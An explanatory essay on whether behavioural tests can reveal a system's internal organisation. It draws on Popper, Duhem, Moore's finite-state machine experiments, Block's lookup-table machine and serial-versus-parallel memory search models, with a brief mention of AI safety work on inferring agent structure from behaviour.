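# Can Behaviour Reveal Internal Organisation? Behavioural Tests, Rival Mechanisms and Falsifiability

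## Behaviour, internal organisation and Popper's demand for refutability

Scientists often have to infer how a system works without looking inside it. Psychologists infer how memory works from what people recall and how quickly they recall it. Neurologists infer how the brain's functions are divided from the abilities a patient has lost, and computer scientists infer how a neural network reaches its answers by asking it questions. The evidence in each case is *behaviour*, which is everything an observer can record from outside a system: its outputs, errors and response times for given inputs. The conclusion concerns *internal organisation*, the states, representations, processes and connections inside the system that produce the behaviour. *Behavioural validation* means testing a claim about internal organisation by comparing the behaviour it predicts with the behaviour observed.

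Different internal organisations can produce the same behaviour, so a successful prediction may support several rival accounts equally. A failed prediction may not count against an account, because its defenders can often blame another assumption used in the test. Philosophers of science developed most of the analysis of these two problems with physics in mind, but a much simpler example can illustrate both.

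### Two boxes that square numbers

Two sealed boxes each have a keypad, on which a user types a whole number n, and a display, which then shows n squared. One box multiplies n by itself. The other adds up the first n odd numbers, so for n = 4 it computes 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. This always works because the difference between k² and (k + 1)² is 2k + 1, which is the next odd number. The running total therefore passes through every smaller square before it reaches n².

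As a matter of algebra, the two boxes will always give the same answers, so no list of answers, however long, can support one account of what is inside over the other.

Response times look more promising, but they distinguish the boxes only with the help of *linking assumptions*, the extra premises that connect an internal organisation to observable behaviour. Suppose that one multiplication takes a millisecond whatever the number, one addition also takes a millisecond, and nothing else takes any time. The multiplying box then always answers after one millisecond and the adding box after n milliseconds, so a user with a good stopwatch can tell them apart in two trials. But an engineer who wanted to hide the difference could build a third box that multiplies once and then idles for n − 1 milliseconds before it lights the display.

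| Box | Answer for n = 10 | Time for n = 10 | Time for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies once | 100 | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Adds n odd numbers | 100 | 10 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Multiplies once, then idles | 100 | 10 ms | 1,000 ms |

Idle steps can slow a box down, but they cannot make the adding box square 1,000 in a millisecond. To do that, the box would have to add faster as n grows, or add too fast for the stopwatch to register. So a quick answer can rule out a long procedure, provided there is some limit on how fast a single step can go, while a slow answer rules out rather little.

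Errors provide similar evidence. If the adding box occasionally skips a term, it will go wrong more often for large n, and a single skip will leave the answer short by an odd number (93 instead of 100 if it misses the 7). A multiplying box with ordinary faults would probably show some other pattern. This inference also rests on a premise about how the machinery fails, and a determined engineer could again fake the result.

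Two organisations are *behaviourally equivalent* when they predict the same behaviour in every test under consideration. Under the assumptions above, the multiplying and adding boxes are equivalent if the tests record only answers, but not if they also record times. The idling and adding boxes are equivalent in both cases. *Mimicry* occurs when one kind of model reproduces the predictions of a different kind. It also occurs among real theories. The psychologist John Anderson proved a mimicry result for theories of mental imagery, and models that search memory one item at a time can imitate models that search it all at once.

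Cognitive scientists call systems *weakly equivalent* if they compute the same input-output function, and *strongly equivalent* if they also compute it by the same procedure. All three boxes are weakly equivalent, but the adding box is not strongly equivalent to either of the others. Psychologists normally want strong equivalence. A pocket calculator gives the same answers as a careful person, but nobody takes it for a theory of how people do arithmetic. The textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* lists three sorts of evidence that bear on strong equivalence: errors, intermediate states and the relative complexity of problems. The adding box's intermediate states would be the totals 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and seeing them would normally mean opening the box.

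The same textbook describes a case in which researchers inferred a procedure from a match in behaviour. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a neural network, made of simple processors that pass signals along weighted connections, to turn English verbs from the present tense into the past. Its performance changed during training much as children's does. They concluded that a mechanism with no explicit rules can produce lawful behaviour. *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* argues that this conclusion went further than the evidence, because they had published no analysis of the network's structure to show that it worked without rules. When other researchers interpreted the internal structure of such networks, it became harder to distinguish them from rule-based models.

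### What Popper asked for

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, wanted a criterion that would separate empirical science from mathematics, metaphysics and (in his view) Freudian psychoanalysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he was responding to the logical empiricists, who counted a statement as meaningful only if someone could in principle verify it. Popper (1959) replaced verification with refutation in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934.

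Popper demanded refutability because observations never entail a universal law, but they can contradict one. No number of white swans establishes that all swans are white, but one black swan shows that they are not. So in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the book's opening chapter, he required that experience be able to refute an empirical system, not that it be able to prove the system true. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" fails this requirement because no weather could contradict it, while "It will rain here tomorrow" passes. Popper called a theory that survives its tests "corroborated", meaning only that it has, for the time being, given scientists no reason to discard it.

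Popper gives the exact definition in the fourth chapter, *Falsifiability*. He called all conceivable singular statements of fact, whether true or false, basic statements. A theory is falsifiable if it divides them into two non-empty classes: the statements it contradicts and the statements it permits. The statements it contradicts are its *potential falsifiers*, which Popper also described more loosely as the possible observations that the theory forbids. A theory implies that all its potential falsifiers are false, but it implies nothing about whether the permitted statements are true.

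Successes therefore don't support a theory if they would have occurred whether or not it was true. Popper's example was the law that all planets move in circles. Any three positions that are not in a straight line lie on some circle, so three such sightings of a planet will agree with the law whatever the planet's true path. A fourth sighting could refute the law, because it might not lie on the same circle.

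Popper also distinguished falsifiability from falsification. Falsifiability is a logical relation between a theory and possible observations, whereas falsification is a judgement scientists make, for which Popper set stricter requirements. He held that scientists should reject a theory only when they find a reproducible effect that contradicts it, not because of a few stray results. He remarked in a note that the experiment that refutes a theory is usually one designed to decide between two hypotheses by testing a point on which they differ. For claims about internal organisation, such an experiment is a *discriminating test*, one for which the rival organisations predict different results once researchers have fixed the linking assumptions in advance. Fixing them in advance prevents the engineer from adding idle steps after seeing the times.

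### Claims that something is in there somewhere

Popper observed that laws of nature work like prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, can be stated as "there is no perpetual motion machine". Statements of the form "there is a so-and-so", which he called strictly existential, forbid nothing. Finding a white raven verifies "there are white ravens", but years of searching without finding one do not refute it, since nobody can search the whole of space and time. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) gave the example of the claim that there is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear. A performance that fails to produce the devil does not refute this claim, because the performers may have left out some essential detail.

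"Somewhere inside this system there is a representation of X" has nearly the same form. It is not strictly existential in Popper's sense, because it refers to one particular finite system, which someone could in principle search. In practice, the claim is hard to refute because the observer examines the system only from outside, and because the claim leaves open what would count as a representation. It might be a single stored symbol or a pattern across thousands of connections. If the expected behaviour fails to appear, a defender can say that the representation is idle or in some other format.

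A related claim on Popper's list is that all human actions are egotistic. No generous act can refute it, because an egotistic motive may always lie hidden behind the act. The claim looks like a universal law, but in effect it amounts to positing a certain inner cause for every action without specifying what other effects that cause would have to produce.

An existential claim can become testable as part of a wider theory. Popper's example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. The bare claim that this element existed was irrefutable and useless to chemists. All attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, which gave chemists something definite to look for. In a later note, Popper allowed that an existential statement can also make the wider theory it belongs to more testable.

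Claims about the boxes can be made refutable in the same way. The claim that a box keeps a running total rules out nothing by itself. Suppose we add that the total climbs through the squares at one step per millisecond and that the display shows its final value. The claim then rules out an instant answer to n = 1,000 and, if anyone opens the box, a register that jumps from 0 straight to the final value. Making claims about minds or networks testable consists largely of adding assumptions like these.

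### When a prediction fails

Those added assumptions create a difficulty of their own. Let H be a claim about internal organisation, let A be the linking assumptions together with everything else that the test takes for granted, and let O be the predicted observation. The prediction has the form:

(H and A) → O

If O fails to occur, H and A cannot both be true, but H may still be true. Popper set out this inference himself, using a single letter for the theory and the starting conditions together, and said explicitly that it refutes the whole system rather than any particular statement in it. If O does occur, even less follows, because a different H with a different A may imply the same O. Suppose that H is "this box multiplies" and A includes "the box never idles". A time of twenty milliseconds for n = 20 shows that at least one of H and A is false.

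The French physicist Pierre Duhem had made this point about physics in 1906. His example in *Physical Theory and Experiment* was F. E. Neumann's hypothesis that in polarised light the vibration runs parallel to what opticians call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener deduced from it that a beam of light and its own reflection, meeting under certain conditions, should produce alternate dark and light bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that the hypothesis was false. But his deduction also relied on other premises, including that the intensity of light at a point measures the mean kinetic energy of the vibration there. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis could be kept if intensity was taken to measure potential energy instead. The disputed premise was a linking assumption, since it connected a vibration that nobody could see to a mark on a photographic plate.

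Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor. Unlike a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one at a time, a doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to guess where the illness is from disorders that affect the whole body. If anything, the comparison fits psychologists better than physicists.

Duhem also denied that physics has crucial experiments, meaning experiments that establish one hypothesis by eliminating its competitor. Newton's particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. Duhem held that this result counted against Newton's optics as a whole but left open which part of it was wrong. Even if the particle hypothesis were false, it would not follow that light is a wave in the ether, because a physicist can never be sure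 of having listed all the possibilities. James Clerk Maxwell later proposed another, that light is a periodic electrical disturbance. Duhem thought that "good sense" ends such disputes. Jean-Baptiste Biot, for example, had defended the particle theory with one correction after another, but he gave it up after Foucault's experiment, although he was not logically required to.

In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge. He argued that we test statements about the world against experience together, and that a person can keep any one of them by changing enough of the others. Philosophers now call this the Duhem-Quine thesis. According to the editors of a reprint of Duhem, Donald Gillies thinks the two men's arguments differ too much for the joint name to make historical sense, while Larry Laudan holds that the dramatic versions of such theses are false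 and the true versions are harmless.

Popper accepted that nobody can conclusively prove an empirical theory false. He had said so from the start, and in 1982 he complained that an entire literature rested on confusing that kind of proof with falsifiability. His example of a falsification that was good enough is an inference about the inside of the atom from observations made outside it. In J. J. Thomson's model, the positive charge filled the atom's whole volume. Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden shot alpha particles at thin gold leaf, and about one in twenty thousand bounced back. Ernest Rutherford compared this to a fifteen-inch shell rebounding from tissue paper. Thomson's model did not make the rebounds logically impossible, but Rutherford and Bohr agreed that physics needed a different model.

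Popper also thought that scientists can often locate the fault. A failed prediction does not count against any part of a system that it does not depend on. If scientists add a new hypothesis to well-tested laws and only the hypothesis's previously untested consequences fail, they can reasonably blame the hypothesis. He later argued against Quine that a counterexample may satisfy every axiom of a theory except one. These methods are not foolproof, and Popper pointed out that decisive advances sometimes come from revising the premise that everyone considered innocuous, as Einstein did with simultaneity.

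The rest of Popper's answer is a rule of conduct. People can always protect a theory by adding a convenient hypothesis, adjusting a definition, or doubting the competence of the experimenter or the theorist, and Popper proposed that scientists decide not to do this. Under the rule in *Falsifiability*, a new auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the system more testable, and scientists must then judge the altered system as a new one. (He made an exception for harmless one-off excuses, such as an error in a measurement that nobody can repeat.) His example of a bad auxiliary was the hypothesis of George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that moving bodies contract, which reconciled the existing theory with the failure of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley to detect the earth's motion through the ether. Popper wrote in 1934 that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. After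 a correction by Adolf Grünbaum, he conceded that this was a mistake and said only that the hypothesis was less testable than special relativity. His concession makes being ad hoc a matter of degree, and it shows that Popper himself could misjudge a case under his own rule.

The idle steps are a fair test of the rule. Someone claims that a box multiplies, finds that its times grow with n, and says that it must be idling. So far, this only rescues the claim from refutation. Now suppose the box has a second key for doubling a number, and the defender adds that the delay comes from a timer that runs on whatever number the user types. Doubling 1,000 should then take a full second too. The amended claim rules out a result that the original allowed, and anyone with a stopwatch can check it.

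### Which premise, and which rival

Popper's reply is most convincing when the auxiliary assumptions are better supported than the hypothesis under test, which is often not the case in psychology. In *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, Oude Maatman (2025) discusses the complaint that many psychological theories yield a hypothesis only when combined with a large number of auxiliary assumptions, often ones nobody has evaluated. He divides the resulting problems into two kinds, using terms from a survey by the philosopher Kyle Stanford.

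*Holistic underdetermination* means that a failed prediction does not show which premise is at fault. The premises include assumptions about the validity of the measurements, the make-up of the sample, the conduct of the experimenter and the choice of statistics. A defender of the theory can also always blame the assumption that nothing unknown interfered, by suggesting a hidden factor. Testing these auxiliary assumptions separately helps, but Oude Maatman warns that it can lead to a regress in which each check on an experiment needs its own check.

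*Contrastive underdetermination* is the problem of deciding which theory is right when a prediction succeeds, since other theories always predict the same result, including some that nobody has thought of yet. The number of these rivals depends on how precise the prediction is. A forecast of "some positive correlation" excludes only the theories that predict no correlation or a negative one, while a precise forecast that comes true is compatible with far fewer theories.

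The two kinds need different remedies. Better instruments and more careful controls reduce the doubt about which premise failed, but they may not help researchers choose between rivals. A user can check a million answers from a squaring box, with no questionable assumption in the procedure, and be no closer to knowing how the box computes them. Choosing between rivals takes a test for which they predict different results, and even a good test separates only the rivals that somebody has proposed. Researchers call an organisation *identifiable* when the available evidence would single it out from all rivals in a stated class. The class has to be stated because, as Duhem argued against crucial experiments, researchers can't be sure they have listed every possible rival.

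Both problems turn up in current arguments about artificial intelligence. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) applies Popper's requirement to reports that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can derive new science. He objects that outsiders cannot search the training data to check whether a result is new, that continual model updates prevent others from reproducing the work, and that reports omit the human side of the conversation and the failed attempts. The dispute is over the source of the result, not its correctness. If the model could have reasoned its way to the result, recalled a text or followed a human's hints, the result alone is not enough to establish which happened.

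The claim that a box computes n² by adding odd numbers rules out every display except n², so the display could have refuted it but did not. But every other method of squaring rules out the same displays, so passing the test gives the adding account no advantage over any of them. Any attempt at behavioural validation therefore has to establish which observations the claim ruled out and which rival claims ruled out the same ones.

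## What experiments on a finite-state machine can settle

The squaring boxes don't show how much an observer with unlimited time and perfect records could learn about a machine from the outside. The American mathematician Edward Moore worked this out for a very simple class of machines in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956).

A Moore machine has a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols, a rule that fixes the next state for every combination of state and input, and an output symbol for each state. Some definitions, such as the one in *Moore machines duality* (Peyrière, 2020), add a fixed starting state. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) leaves it out because the starting state is one of the things the experimenter is trying to find out in Moore's experiments. The experimenter reads the current output, feeds in a finite sequence of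 inputs and records the output after each one, without seeing the states.

### Two machines that no test separates

The parity machine below shows 0 if it has received an even number of 1s and 1 if it has received an odd number. The counter tracks the number of 1s modulo 4 (the remainder after division by 4), but it too shows only whether the number is odd or even.

| Machine | State | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
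|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Even | 0 | Even | Odd |
| Parity | Odd | 1 | Odd | Even |
| Counter | A | 0 | A | B |
| Counter | B | 1 | B | C |
| Counter | C | 0 | C | D |
| Counter | D | 1 | D | A |

If the parity machine starts in Even and the counter starts in A, the input sequence 1, 1, 0, 1 takes the parity machine through Even, Odd, Even, Even, Odd and the counter through A, B, C, C, D. Both display 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Their outputs will always agree, because A and C can be paired with Even, and B and D with Odd. Paired states have the same output, and any input takes a pair of states to another pair. If every step takes the same time in both machines, timing them won't distinguish them either.

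The difference between the counter and the parity machine is still real. After two 1s, the counter is in a different state from the one it started in, and an engineer who opened it could see this, but the difference never affects the output.

Merging A with C and B with D turns the counter into the parity machine, and any other machine with redundant states can be reduced in the same way. Two states are equivalent if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both. Calude and colleagues prove that merging all equivalent states gives a machine with the fewest states needed to produce the behaviour. This *minimal machine* is unique apart from the labels on its states. They construct it using only the original machine's responses.

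Peyrière works through an example of a three-state machine that displays 1 whenever the current run of 1s in its input has an odd length. Two of its states display 0. The machine enters one when another 1 makes the run even, and the other when a 0 interrupts an odd run. Given the same later inputs, both states lead to the same outputs, so the minimal machine has only two states.

Behaviour therefore determines the minimal machine, but it does not show whether the device in the box is minimal. In Popper's terms, the same outputs would falsify both "this box contains the counter" and "this box contains the parity machine".

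Calude and colleagues also define a stricter relation, *strong simulation*, which requires a map from the states of one machine to the states of the other that preserves every transition. The pairing above is such a map from the counter to the parity machine. No such map exists in the other direction, because two 1s return the parity machine to its starting state but take the counter from A to C.

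### What Moore proved

Another machine has states numbered 0 to 999. It displays 0 in even-numbered states and 1 in odd-numbered ones. An input of 0 leaves its state unchanged, and an input of 1 moves it up by one state until it reaches 999, where it stays. Starting from state 0, it behaves exactly like the parity machine for any sequence of fewer than a thousand inputs. But after a thousand 1s, the parity machine displays 0 and this one displays 1.

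Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have produced the same results but that some further experiment could tell apart from the original. No finite series of correct outputs can therefore establish that a box reports parity, though a single wrong output refutes that claim.

A rival needs many states to match the parity machine for that long before differing from it, though. Suppose the rival has n states, which makes n + 2 with the parity machine's two. We can sort all of these states into groups by their outputs, then split any group whose members go to different groups on the same input, and repeat until nothing splits. The sort by output gives at least two groups, each later round adds at least one, and there can't be more than n + 2, so the splitting ends after at most n rounds. Each round corresponds to looking one input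 further ahead. If the rival is not behaviourally equivalent to the parity machine, some sequence of at most n inputs will therefore make their outputs differ. A rival that matches the parity machine for 999 inputs but differs later must have at least 1,000 states.

Finding that sequence may be hopeless in practice. A machine with eighty states can work like a combination lock, imitating the parity machine until it receives one particular run of forty 0s and 1s out of about a trillion possible runs of that length.

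Another of Moore's theorems concerns the starting state. He described a machine in which some experiment can distinguish any two states, although no single experiment can always reveal which state the machine started in:

| State | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the machine displays 0, it is in state 1, 2 or 3. An input of 0 distinguishes state 2 from the other two, but it sends both 1 and 3 to state 4, after which no further input can reveal which of them was the starting point. An input of 1 distinguishes state 3 but sends both 1 and 2 to state 3, so those two can no longer be told apart. Calude and colleagues note that later researchers treated this as a discrete model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. An experimenter could identify the starting state by feeding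 0 to one copy of the machine and 1 to another in the same state, or by resetting a single machine to that state between the two inputs, but psychologists can't copy or reset the people they test.

Moore also proved that a single finite experiment can identify the minimal machine, which he called the reduced form, if the experimenter knows the possible inputs and outputs, an upper limit on the number of states, and that the machine is *strongly connected*. A machine is strongly connected if every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of inputs.

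This works because the limit makes the list of candidates finite. With four states, two inputs and two outputs, a state table has eight transitions with four options each and four outputs with two options each, which makes 4⁸ × 2⁴ = 1,048,576 possible tables. The experimenter lists every table in every possible starting state and crosses out the candidates that would not have produced the recorded outputs. If two remaining candidates could still behave differently, some input sequence would make their outputs differ, and feeding that sequence to the machine eliminates at least one of them. Eventually all the remaining candidates would give the same outputs for any further inputs.

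Strong connection ensures that this covers the whole machine. In a machine without it, the first input might blow a fuse, so that the machine displays 0 forever afterwards. If that input was a 1, the experimenter will never learn what a 0 would have done. The counter meets all of Moore's conditions, and the experiment would correctly identify its reduced form as the parity machine, but it would not reveal that the box contains a counter.

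### A table of every conversation

The most extreme rival to any account of what is inside a system is a table that lists an output for every possible history of inputs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used such a table to attack a behavioural definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He began from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

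Block imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He also described a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, which amounts to a Moore machine with a separate state for every point a conversation can reach.

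The table would be absurdly large. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of strings just 100 words long is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰

Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, there would still be 10¹³⁰ to store, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's own rough estimate for an hour-long test with a hundred sentences was 10¹⁵⁰⁰. A limit on physical size therefore excludes the table, even though nothing the judge reads on the screen counts against it.

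Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That seems a fair defence of an argument against a definition. But someone who wants to know what is inside an actual system can reasonably dismiss a rival mechanism too large to fit in the universe.

He also suggested ways of making the machine smaller. Limiting it to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words, would cut the number of 100-word strings to about 10²⁹³. The machine might also need fewer conversation trees if it used tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rules out such hybrids by insisting that the table be exhaustive. This is reasonable, because the more tricks the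 program uses, the less obvious it is that it lacks intelligence.

Shieber (2006) defended the Turing test by arguing that passing it can be statistical, rather than logical, proof of intelligence, given weak assumptions about which machines could really exist. *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (Shieber, 2014) uses the radius of a memorising machine's storage and the density of the information in it to calculate the longest test the machine could support. A store a thousand times wider holds a billion times as much, but with 20,000 choices for each word, that is enough for only about two more words of conversation.

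However, adding a resource limit changes the kind of claim being tested. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had urged Block to accept an amended definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it places a condition on the internal processing. He added that the condition might not exclude enough. A computer that calculated the motion of every particle in someone's body could reproduce that person's answers, and it might need no more hardware to run for a decade than for an hour. Whether or not such a computer would be intelligent, its internal organisation would be very different from a person's.

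### Size as evidence about structure

Some AI safety researchers study the same problem because they want to know whether a system that acts as if it has goals also has internal machinery for pursuing them. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* is about the conditions under which agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Tyler Tracy discussed some simple cases in a 2024 forum post, *when does external behaviour imply interal structure*.

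Tracy compared programs that look up every action in a table, programs that apply fixed rules to the current input, and programs that keep an internal model of their surroundings. A table for adding two ten-digit numbers needs 10²⁰ entries, while an addition routine is short, so the length of the program can rule out the table. A program with no memory will fail if the task is to repeat the previous number. But winning at the racing game Mario Kart doesn't show whether a program keeps track of its opponents or only reacts to what is on the screen.

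A commenter objected that even a box that sends a current down a wire when someone presses its red button need not contain a simple switch. The button might send a radio signal to a nearby receiver wired to a second circuit, which does some computing and then signals the box to switch the current on. Concluding that the box contains only a switch requires assuming that it works in the simplest possible way. Tracy replied that other measurements, such as the delay after each press, could narrow the options. A fast enough response would indeed exclude a long computation, but it might not exclude a short one.

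Alfred Harwood quantified the argument from length in a 2025 post, *ruling out lookup tables*. He defined a lookup table as a program that must store some representation of every input and output, however compressed. If the table has N entries, all different, they take up at least N log₂ N bits. His example was a one-million-bit program that appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any input. A table of that size has room for about 63,000 entries, half of them inputs and half outputs, so roughly 31,500 correct answers to different inputs would show that the program is not a lookup table.

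Tests are not enough to show what the program is. Harwood pointed out that it might compute another function that agrees on the inputs tested. Commenters added that real programs often mix calculation with lookup. For example, a program could calculate the last digit of a number and then look up that digit's square in a ten-row table. Harwood accepted that his bound applies only to programs that consist entirely of a table.

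The figure of a million bits in this example, like the limit on states in Moore's theorem, is an assumption the experimenter did not get from the outputs. More recent work also relies on such assumptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives a precise account of how well an observer can infer an agent's beliefs, but only on the assumption that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour.

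Restrictions like these need their own evidence, and some are much easier to support than others. Anyone with access to a program can check its length. Skull size limits what a brain can store, but converting that limit into a number of states requires a theory of how brains store information. A general preference for the simplest mechanism is harder to justify, because neither evolution nor neural network training guarantees a system without redundant states. That preference would give the right answer for the parity machine in the first table and the wrong one for the counter, even though the evidence is the same for both.

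## Whether memory search is serial or parallel

Moore's experimenter recorded only outputs, but psychologists can also time them. Saul Sternberg's *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966) used response times to argue that people search a short memorised list one item at a time. Within about five years, other psychologists had shown that a search that examines every item at once could produce the same times.

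### The straight line

Sternberg showed eight students a random series of one to six digits, each for 1.2 seconds. After a two-second pause and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the digit had been in the series and another if it had not, and then tried to recall the series in order. The students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials, so the response times measure how long people take to use information they almost certainly remember.

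The average response time rose by 37.9 milliseconds for each extra digit, and a straight line accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variation in the averages. The line extends back to 397 milliseconds at zero digits. Sternberg attributed this time to processes that do not depend on the length of the series, such as taking in the test digit and moving the hand. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind for well over a hundred trials, and the slope was 38.3 milliseconds per digit.

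Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, at 25 to 30 digits per second. That is about four times as fast as people can say digits to themselves, so the silent rehearsal the students reported was probably a separate process.

Sternberg also concluded that the search is *exhaustive*, meaning that it continues to the end even after finding a match. If it stopped at a match, a "no" would take s comparisons for a series of s digits, while a "yes" would take (s + 1)/2 on average, so response time would rise half as steeply with s for "yes" answers. In the first experiment the two slopes were nearly equal for series of two to six digits, although "yes" answers to a single digit were unusually fast. He suggested that an exhaustive search could be efficient, despite the extra comparisons, if checking for a match is slow and would interrupt the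 scan.

Sternberg considered parallel search, in which all the comparisons start together. If they also ended together, longer lists would take no extra time, but they did. If the comparison times vary and the answer has to wait for the slowest, the average response time will rise with the number of digits, just as the last of six runners usually finishes later than the last of two. If the comparison times are also independent of one another, there is a mathematical limit to how steeply the average can rise, and the times for "no" answers rose more steeply than that.

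### A parallel search with the same response times

The independence condition excludes an important kind of parallel search. To see why, suppose that the duration of one comparison follows an exponential distribution with mean m. This distribution is memoryless, so a comparison that has already run for 50 milliseconds has, on average, as long left as one that has just started. A serial search through n items takes n × m on average.

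A parallel search has *unlimited capacity* if each comparison runs at full speed however many others are running. With n comparisons under way, there are n chances of a finish at every moment, so the first finish comes after m/n on average. The next comes after a further m/(n − 1), and so on, until the last remaining comparison takes a further m. The average total is

m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n)

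If a parallel search divides a fixed capacity equally among the comparisons still running, each of the n comparisons starts at 1/n of full speed, so the first finish takes m on average instead of m/n. The search then redistributes the freed capacity among the remaining n − 1 comparisons, and the next finish takes another m on average. The total is the sum of n independent waiting times, each exponential with mean m. A serial search produces the same sum, so the two searches have the same distribution of response times, not just the same average.

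| Items | Serial | Parallel, fixed capacity | Parallel, unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 76 ms | 76 ms | 57 ms |
| 3 | 114 ms | 114 ms | 70 ms |
| 4 | 152 ms | 152 ms | 79 ms |
| 6 | 228 ms | 228 ms | 93 ms |

The match between the serial and parallel models does not depend on the exponential distribution. If each comparison needs a certain amount of work and the system always works at the same total rate, the search takes the same time whether the comparisons run one after another or all at once. Similarly, a computer that switches rapidly between two jobs finishes the pair as soon as one that does them in order.

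With a larger value of m, the unlimited-capacity model can match the total increase in time but not the straight line. If m is 131 milliseconds, going from one digit to six adds 190 milliseconds, about what the students needed, but the second digit adds 66 milliseconds and the sixth only 22. Sternberg tested this exponential version separately and found that the averages departed significantly from the curve it predicts. *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) states that unlimited-capacity searches with variable comparison times always predict a curve that flattens. The straight line therefore counts heavily against that class of parallel search, but not against parallel searches with limited capacity.

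It would have been more informative if response times had stayed the same as the number of items in memory grew. A serial search could get through six items as quickly as one only if it made each comparison six times as fast, which is hard to believe. The squaring boxes showed the same asymmetry between quick and slow answers.

Some researchers knew that parallel search can produce the same rising response times as serial search, but still called the search serial because they thought this was the simpler explanation. Townsend doubted that it always was. In some search tasks, practice makes response times almost level, which suggests that practised people search in parallel. If they searched in parallel from the start, practice only had to increase their capacity, whereas if they began with serial search, they had to switch to a different kind of mechanism. Townsend also thought that when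 researchers call a search serial for convenience, the label tends to become accepted as fact.

*Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011) describes serial and parallel models as "shockingly hard to tell apart". This is partly because researchers have often confused the order of processing with capacity, the stopping rule, and whether one comparison affects another. All of these affect the slope of the line relating response time to the number of items in memory. In better tests, researchers hold some of them constant, or at least state their assumptions about them.

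### Slowing one comparison at a time

One such test keeps the number of items fixed and slows each comparison separately. It developed from a method Sternberg published in 1969 for finding separate stages of processing. The experimenter needs two manipulations and must assume that each lengthens one process without affecting the other. Psychologists call this assumption *selective influence*.

Suppose a search consists of two processes that each take 100 milliseconds normally and 150 when slowed. The *interaction contrast* is the search time with both slowed, minus the two times with only one slowed, plus the time with neither slowed. In a serial search, each delay adds 50 milliseconds regardless of the other, so the contrast is 300 − 250 − 250 + 200 = 0. A parallel search that waits for both processes takes 50 milliseconds longer if either or both are slowed, so the contrast is 150 − 150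 − 150 + 100 = −50. A parallel search that stops when the first process finishes takes longer only if both are slowed, so the contrast is 150 − 100 − 100 + 100 = 50.

| Organisation | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 ms | 250 ms | 300 ms | 0 |
| Parallel, waits for both | 100 ms | 150 ms | 150 ms | −50 ms |
| Parallel, stops at the first | 100 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | +50 ms |
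| Parallel, shares a fixed capacity, waits for both | 200 ms | 250 ms | 300 ms | 0 |

Real durations vary from trial to trial, but Townsend reports proofs that the signs stay the same for independent parallel processes. The test therefore detects some parallel searches that would appear serial on Sternberg's evidence. Suppose each comparison averages 38 milliseconds when it runs alone, 51 when two run together and 73 when four do, with no redistribution when one finishes. If the durations are exponentially distributed, the average search times lie on the same straight line as those of a serial search, but the contrast is negative.

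The search in the last row of the table, which redistributes a fixed capacity, gives a contrast of zero, like a serial search. It violates selective influence, because slowing one comparison delays when the other receives the freed capacity. The test therefore excludes this rival only by assumption, and an experimenter who finds a contrast of zero needs some other reason to think that the two comparisons don't share resources. A clearly negative contrast is more decisive, at least if the manipulations work as intended.

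A small experiment can easily miss an interaction, so a contrast of zero does not show that there is none. Townsend notes that many studies found additive effects but that some may have lacked the statistical power to detect an interaction.

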